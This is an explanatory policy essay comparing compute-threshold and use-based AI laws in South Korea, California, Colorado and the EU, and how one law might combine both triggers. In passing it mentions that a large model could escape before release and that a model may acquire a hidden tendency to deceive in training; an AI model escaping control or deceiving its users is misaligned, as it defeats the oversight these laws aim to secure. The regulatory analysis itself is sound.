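### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The president signed an enforcement decree that supplies many of the details the day before the act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The decree took effect with the act (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

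The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 of the act requires safety measures for "high-performance" AI, while Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI. Training compute determines whether AI is high-performance, and use determines whether it is high-impact. If a system is both, its company has both sets of duties.

The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as the American state laws. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model had yet reached it, though the government expected some to do so soon. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude releases are also below it.

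High-impact uses include hiring, lending and public services. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* also lists the assessment of schoolchildren, and lets the government add other areas by decree if they significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. A company with a high-impact system has to manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically possible and provide human supervision. As in the EU, a company can therefore have substantial duties even if its model is small.

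The government has postponed penalties under the act. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the science ministry refused to suspend the act's duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and suspend fines temporarily. According to the Asia Business Daily, this guidance period will last at least a year. If it began when the act took effect, no company will pay a fine before late January 2027.

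IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticized the decree before it took effect for adding no high-impact uses and setting the compute threshold very high. It quoted ministry documents in which officials described the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government revised the decree in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) mentions changes to public procurement and support for vulnerable groups and start-ups, but none to either trigger.

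South Korea's example shows that a legislature can put compute and use triggers in one short law and have both take effect on the same day. We don't yet know whether either trigger works, because companies have had little to fear from breaking the rules.

### California's separate laws

In California, SB 53 covers frontier models, and other laws cover particular uses of AI. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations that apply existing discrimination law to automated employment decisions, including those made with tools such as résumé screeners. These regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, three months before SB 53. The state's privacy regulator also adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions, and businesses already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027.

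The legislature has since gone further with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the bill proposed to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Labour unions sponsored it, and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it for what it called "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

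The word "solely" could weaken the law considerably, because a person's involvement offers little protection if that person simply accepts the software's result, as happened in the Dutch benefit cases and the wrongful arrests.

California also regulates some uses of large models. SB 1119, signed the same month, requires independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots and lets families sue over actual harm to a child. Its coverage depends on a chatbot's purpose and its users' age, so it could apply to a model trained with more or less than 10^26 FLOP. It deals with the kind of harm alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

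Separate laws are easier to amend. Legislators can change the threshold in SB 53 without reopening a dispute between employers and unions, whereas the EU had to negotiate changes to high-risk uses, sexual imagery and the AI Office's powers in a single package. But SB 53 has no counterpart to Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, so a Californian employer that builds a disciplinary tool on a frontier model can read what the developer publishes but has no right under SB 53 to further information about how the model fails.

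### Colorado's law based on use

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, so the original act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's new law still has a use trigger. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But its duties are much lighter than the old law's. The legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature also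 dropped yearly impact assessments. Companies must still make disclosures and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation.

People who receive an unfavourable decision can still correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. These rights could have helped many of the Dutch parents. But EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to use such technology are exempt and that individuals can't sue under the law.

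The change moves much of the work from the company to the people it has harmed. Suppose a faulty screener wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants and 3% of them ask for a review. Even if every review succeeds, the other 9,700 remain rejected. If the company had been required to test the screener each year, it might have caught the fault before most of those rejections.

The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. When Polis signed it, Elon Musk's company xAI had a legal challenge pending, which Davis Wright Tremaine warned could delay that date.

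### Evidence on displacement

The record so far doesn't fit well with the claim that compute rules displace use rules. If they did, we would expect use rules to do worse where a legislature has adopted both.

| Jurisdiction | Compute-based duties | Use-based duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Began August 2, 2025 and became enforceable August 2, 2026, both as planned | Listed uses postponed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027; products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 |
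| South Korea | Began January 22, 2026, as planned; fines suspended | Same |
| California | SB 53 began January 1, 2026, as planned | Employment regulations began October 1, 2025; SB 947 signed September 30, 2026 |
| Colorado | None | Postponed from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced by a narrower law due January 1, 2027 |

The EU is the critics' best example. The compute rules began on time on August 2, 2025, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for systems that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The regulation delaying them entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before they would have applied. The original act already had the compute rules start a year before the rules on listed uses, and the delay extended that gap to 28 months.

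For some systems, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company could start selling a résumé screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. The original act contained the same exemption, but the Digital Omnibus gave companies another 16 months to qualify for it. Developers of large models already on the market in August 2025 have no permanent exemption and must comply by August 2027.

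Yet the same regulation added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people. The ban does not depend on compute, and it took effect on December 2, 2026, less than five months after the regulation became law. European legislators were evidently still concerned about present harm and acted quickly on this kind, although they put off action on another.

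Colorado is clearer evidence against the idea that compute thresholds displace use rules. Its AI act lost its most demanding duties before it applied, even though the state had no compute threshold that could have replaced the act. In California, use rules came both before and after SB 53. In South Korea, compute-based and use-based duties began together, and the same suspension of fines covers both.

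### Other explanations for the delays

The EU's official explanation for the postponement is that preparations were late. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that show companies how to meet legal requirements such as adequate accuracy, were not ready, and neither were many national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites access to standards and guidelines as a reason, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because there was so little guidance.

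The compute rules needed less preparation. A single office in Brussels supervises the models, while high-risk systems need supervisory authorities in all 27 member states. The Commission published guidance for developers of models with systemic risk in July 2025, about two weeks before their duties began, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). It then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and did not publish a draft until May. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that the draft covered only classification and that advice on compliance was still to come.

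This last delay is consistent with a limited form of displacement, in which officials busy with large models had less time for high-risk uses. But European standards bodies write the standards, and national governments set up their own authorities, so the Commission's workload can't explain those delays. Figures on how the Commission divided its staff between the two tasks would help show how much displacement affected the guidance.

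Industry pressure is a better explanation for what happened in Colorado than missing standards, because the state had not tied its act to a set of European-style standards. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the new law followed several years of negotiation between supporters of consumer protection and people concerned about costs, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. The Trump administration also opposed the act. But companies lobbied against compute-based laws too. SB 1047 failed, and SB 53 lost its audits and most of its original penalties. Lobbying explains the difference between the two kinds of law only if it was stronger or more effective against use triggers.

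One reason to expect that is the number of companies affected. The 10^25 threshold directly affects a small group of developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while a rule on hiring, credit and public benefits affects software vendors of every size and the employers, banks and agencies that use their products. Many of them have no specialist staff to interpret an unfinished standard. They also have far more local influence than a few AI companies, since every legislator has employers in their district.

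This explanation fits both the EU and Colorado, and is compatible with SB 947, which survived business opposition but covers a narrower set of decisions. It is only a plausible reading, because the four cases differ in many other ways. If it is right, use triggers are politically fragile because they apply wherever organisations use software to make decisions about people, which is also why reliability-focused critics favour them.

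## How one law could use both triggers

A legislature that wants to cover both faulty decision software and dangerous large models can put both triggers in one act, as the EU and South Korea have. It then has to decide how to join the triggers, which duties to attach to each, and which companies must carry them out. Six invented systems help to compare the options:

- a hospital risk score that took a negligible amount of compute to train
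- an asylum screener, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, or about 8 × 10^22 FLOP
- a large internal model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that only its developer uses
- an efficient internal model that is just as capable but took 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- a hiring tool that runs on another model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- a small poetry generator

Suppose the law's list of uses includes healthcare, asylum and hiring, and its compute rule applies even to models that never leave their developer. Four possible rules would then cover these systems:

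| System | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Listed use | Listed use or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asylum screener | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large internal model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient internal model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hiring tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poetry generator | No | No | No | No |

The number of errors depends on which systems one considers dangerous. Someone who fears both faulty decisions and catastrophes would include every system except the poetry generator. A critic focused on reliability might include only the hospital score, the asylum screener and the hiring tool. Someone who worries only about catastrophes might include the two internal models and the hiring tool, because the model inside the tool could do much more than sort applicants.

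| Dangers that count | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Listed use | Listed use or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 3 misses | 2 misses | 2 misses | No errors |
| Faulty decisions only | 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 2 misses, 2 false alarms | No errors | 2 false alarms |
| Catastrophes only | 1 miss | No errors | 2 misses, 2 false alarms | 2 false alarms |

Each view of danger has a different perfect rule, although everyone agrees on what the six systems are and do. The combined rule is best only for people who think a law should address both dangers.

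The combined rule has no misses in any row, but a rule that covered all AI would have none either. The combined rule looks good partly because the example contains only one harmless system. If the poetry generator ran on a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the combined rule would cover it too. All four rules would miss a small model that a criminal downloads to clone voices, since it took little compute to train and nobody would declare its use.

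### Joining triggers with "or" or "and"

The combined rule uses "or", so it covers any system that meets either trigger. If it used "and", it would cover only the hiring tool.

In general, "or" gives fewer misses and more false alarms, while "and" does the opposite. Suppose a compute trigger misses 40% of dangerous systems and covers 5% of harmless ones, and a use trigger misses 30% and covers 10%. If the errors of the two triggers are unrelated, the results are:

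| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 40% × 30% = 12% | 1 − (95% × 90%) = 14.5% |
| "And" | 1 − (60% × 70%) = 58% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |

In practice, "or" would probably miss fewer than 12%, because use triggers are aimed at the small decision systems that compute triggers miss.

Legislators can add further triggers in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining a general capability threshold with thresholds for specific risks, any one of which would be enough. The specific thresholds would help because a model trained on unusual data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly overall.

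"And" is more useful for narrowing an expensive duty, as in California's heavier tier, which requires both a large model and large revenue. But the extra condition can go out of date. New York's first RAISE Act covered a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. The legislature removed the cost condition in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP cost about $210 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost $103 million in 2026 and $72 million in 2027, when the original act would no longer have covered new models of that size.

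Compute and test results may be a better pair. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that combining them could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. For example, regulators could use 10^25 FLOP as a first filter and apply the full duties only to models that showed dangerous abilities in tests. This would exempt a weak poetry model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the full duties but still cover the efficient internal model.

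### Duties for each trigger

Legislators can avoid waste in a combined rule by attaching separate duties to each trigger. If everyone had the same duties, the hospital would have to protect a simple formula from foreign spies, and the developer of an internal model would have to offer appeals to people it had never made a decision about.

| System | Duties that follow from use | Duties that follow from compute |
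|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Test it on the hospital's own patients; monitor missed cases | None |
| Asylum screener | Test it on real claims; give reasons; offer an appeal | None |
| Both internal models | None | Test for dangerous abilities; prevent theft; report incidents |
| Hiring tool | Test it on real applications; inform applicants; offer an appeal | Same as for the internal models |
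| Poetry generator | None | None |

Field testing matters because a system can perform worse in a particular hospital or office than its seller reports, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan. For a large model, the duties have to begin before release, since the model can be stolen or escape before it has any customers.

Different amounts of compute can also trigger different duties. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes how the US Treasury does this in its rule on investment in Chinese AI companies. The rule prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. For certain deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP, it only requires investors to notify the Treasury.

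Duties triggered by compute could cover reliability. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers would cover errors from unreliable performance as well as misuse and theft. The law could also require a developer to measure how consistently its model performs and give the results to companies that build on it. Ansari points out that existing compute-based rules attach no duties to inference. A combined law could require new tests when a developer lets a model use far more compute for each answer.

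### Developers and deployers

According to CSIS, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would also not directly cover most deployers, the organisations that use AI systems (PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*). Leaving deployers out works for the internal models, because the developer is also the deployer.

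It works less well for the hiring tool. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in tests, but the employer knows which applicants it rejected and how often recruiters overrule the software. A combined law would have to divide the duties accordingly and require the developer to share the information the employer needs.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give reasons to leave technical duties with developers. They object that HB 1709, a Texas bill with a use trigger, would have made deployers answer questions about AI systems that even experts might struggle to answer. They also argue that users usually can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. An employer can still compare a hiring tool's rejections with its recruiters' own judgement, because this requires no knowledge of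 the model's design.

SB 1047 set a fixed compute limit for companies that modify a model, instead of the EU's one-third rule. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company adapting a model for hiring would stay well below either limit, so the original developer would keep the duties triggered by compute.

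*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. But an immigration agency has little reason to volunteer that its own screener wrongly rejected people. For listed uses, a law could require deployers to report serious errors and let the people affected report them too.

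Deployers should not be the only ones who decide whether the law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on New York City's hiring software law, which largely let employers make that decision. If an employer published no audit, outsiders could not tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law. Such cases would be easier to check if employers had to record and explain any claimed exemption in a public register.

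### Counting compute and updating the threshold

The efficient internal model could fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold, depending on what the law counts. Suppose its developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the final training run, 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model, and 2 × 10^25 on a failed stretch of training that had to be restarted. The final run alone is under the threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list generated data and failed runs among the items a law would have to address clearly, and warn that states with the same threshold could treat them differently. A threshold of 10^25 would avoid the problem for this model but create it for smaller ones.

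Regulators also need a way to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what developers report, with no independent technical way to verify it.

Any fixed threshold will become outdated as developers need less compute for a given capability and the largest training runs grow. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that SB 1047's final version had no updating mechanism except an inflation adjustment. They recommend reviews on a fixed schedule by a named body that has enough expertise and must consider specified evidence and public comments.

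Legislators may fear that an agency with this power would gradually bring ordinary software under rules for frontier models. Arnold and Bernardo would prevent this with a purpose clause, which could, for example, limit updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or those that substantially increase a named risk. The agency could not then lower the compute threshold to 10^22 to reach the asylum screener. It would have to rely on the list of uses, which suits that system better.

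A threshold could also move automatically. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that tying it to the largest training runs may keep the number of covered models manageable. Suppose the law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If the largest run uses 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^25 and both internal models are above it. But if the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, the threshold will be 4.8 × 10^26 after two years, and the law will cover neither model, although both will be as capable as before. This kind of rule therefore suits only the dangers that the newest models pose.

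### Alternatives to compute

Replacing compute would change which of the six systems the law covers, but the answer depends on some details about the companies. Suppose that:

- A health-records company with billions of dollars in revenue makes the hospital score, which it applies to 5 million patients a year.
- An immigration agency built its own asylum screener and uses it on 100,000 applicants a year.
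- One leading developer made both the large internal model and the model in the hiring tool. It has billions in revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI research.
- A start-up with little revenue made the efficient internal model and spends $300 million a year on research.
- The hiring tool screens 10 million applicants a year.
- Another start-up made the poetry generator, which has 2 million users.

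The table counts both kinds of danger and leaves out the use trigger:

| Trigger | Dangerous systems covered | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in tests | Both internal models, hiring tool | Hospital score, asylum screener | None |
| More than 1 million users or people affected | Hospital score, hiring tool | Asylum screener, both internal models | Poetry generator |
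| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Hospital score, large internal model, hiring tool | Asylum screener, efficient internal model | None |
| Developer's spending on general-purpose AI research above $1 billion a year | Large internal model, hiring tool | Hospital score, asylum screener, efficient internal model | None |

**Measured capability** deals best with the efficient internal model because it doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal testing centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Brundage and colleagues use a broader definition that covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, though they warn that the number of systems in scope could fluctuate with the pace of progress.

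Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law triggered by capability alone gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Using compute to decide who must run the tests would remove much of this incentive, since developers above the threshold would have to look anyway.

The number of **users** is a closer measure of the harm a system could do, but it depends on whom the law counts. The asylum screener has perhaps a few hundred officials as users, yet it decides the future of 100,000 people. Even if the law counts those people, a threshold of one million would exclude the screener and include the harmless poetry generator. Bommasani and colleagues add that the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know how many users it has. They suggest considering the type of use as well as its extent.

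Revenue is easy to measure and indicates whether a company can afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, prefer it to compute for these reasons. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from exemptions for them. They concede that a low threshold, such as the $5 million in one Colorado proposal, would still cover many start-ups. They also cite a Texas proposal for $100 billion, which could exempt companies whose only business is frontier AI.

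A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its systems are. In the example, a revenue trigger covers the hospital score only because its maker sells a lot of other software, and it misses the asylum screener because a government agency has no sales. The same trigger would cover a poetry generator from a large technology company. Revenue is therefore better for deciding how much a covered company must do than for deciding which systems to cover.

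**Spending** can refer to a single model or to a whole company. Appenzeller and Perault show that it is hard to put a cost on even a single model, because the figure depends on which work is counted. Their example is a model DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the output of another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the training data cost millions, and both companies' related research cost closer to $1 billion in total.

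Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid much of this problem by counting a company's yearly spending. Their **entity-based approach** would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. In their sample text, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where a product's safety depends on the bank's day-to-day behavior. Drugs don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate them one at a time.

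For frontier models, this approach would let the law cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, the theft of a secret training method, or dozens of small models working together. Legislators would also not have to define when an updated model counts as a new one, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two ways their trigger could fail. A company could divide its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and the move would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to companies below the spending threshold, such as the start-up with the efficient internal model, and say they have no very good answer to that. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about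 DeepSeek, a relatively small company whose models became highly influential.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also can't replace a use trigger. They mean it for frontier AI law and expressly leave aside narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, so it wouldn't cover the hospital score.

They also discuss a hybrid in which one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. If the leading developer had also made the efficient internal model, its large model would meet the trigger and the company's duties would extend to the efficient one. The hybrid would also cover most of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, as long as Anthropic had trained at least one model above that threshold. It would still miss a start-up whose only model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

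None of these measures works well enough alone to replace compute everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that training compute may work best as a first filter, and say that legislators should not use it by itself. Deborah Raji, whose work on faulty AI products is central to the reliability critics' case, was one of many contributors to the Bommasani report. She may not agree with every sentence in it, but her involvement suggests that concern about present harm is compatible with a limited role for compute.

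### Objections to a combined law

Most of the cost of a combined law would come from its use trigger, which affects far more organisations than the compute trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that HB 1709's wording could have required an impact assessment from an employer who only advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Legislators could avoid this by covering only systems that score, rank or decide about individual people. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments could be reasonable for systems that decide on loans or health insurance claims.

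Dividing the work between vendors and employers would also help. If 100,000 employers each spent 40 hours assessing a hiring tool, the total would be 4 million hours. If 50 vendors each spent 2,000 hours on thorough tests and every employer spent 4 hours checking the results against its own applicants, the total would be only 500,000 hours. The tests would probably be better too.

The hiring tool meets both triggers, so its vendor, the employer and the model's developer might all have to report the same failure to different offices. A shared reporting system could let one company file the facts and the others add what they know. Arnold and Bernardo suggest merging paperwork for similar models and letting companies apply for exemptions, for example when a model has caused no relevant harm after months of use. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that regulators with technical knowledge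 could grant exemptions quickly. Either exemption process would need expert staff.

Lists of uses go out of date because legislators can't foresee everything people will do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules about use can write today's assumptions into law and block better ways of working. A list of important decisions should last longer than a list of products, because people will still need jobs, medical care and asylum when the software has changed. An agency could also add new kinds of decision after a public consultation. Meanwhile, a compute trigger would cover a large model in an unlisted use, but only for the duties tied to compute. No duties would apply to a small system in an unlisted use until someone updated the list.

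Some writers would keep the two kinds of rule in separate laws. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that calls for comprehensive regulation confuse the use of AI within a country, which governments can regulate fairly easily, with the worldwide race to develop more capable systems, which they can't. Maldonado worries that a combined approach would turn the frontier category into a "catch-all", and recommends separate laws that refer to each other where appropriate.

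An act with separate duties for each trigger answers much of this objection, since the hospital score would never count as a frontier model. Separate laws may still be easier to pass, because anyone who opposes half of a single bill has a reason to reject all of it. Two laws can work almost as well as one if the law on uses gives vendors and employers a right to information from the developers of the models they rely on.
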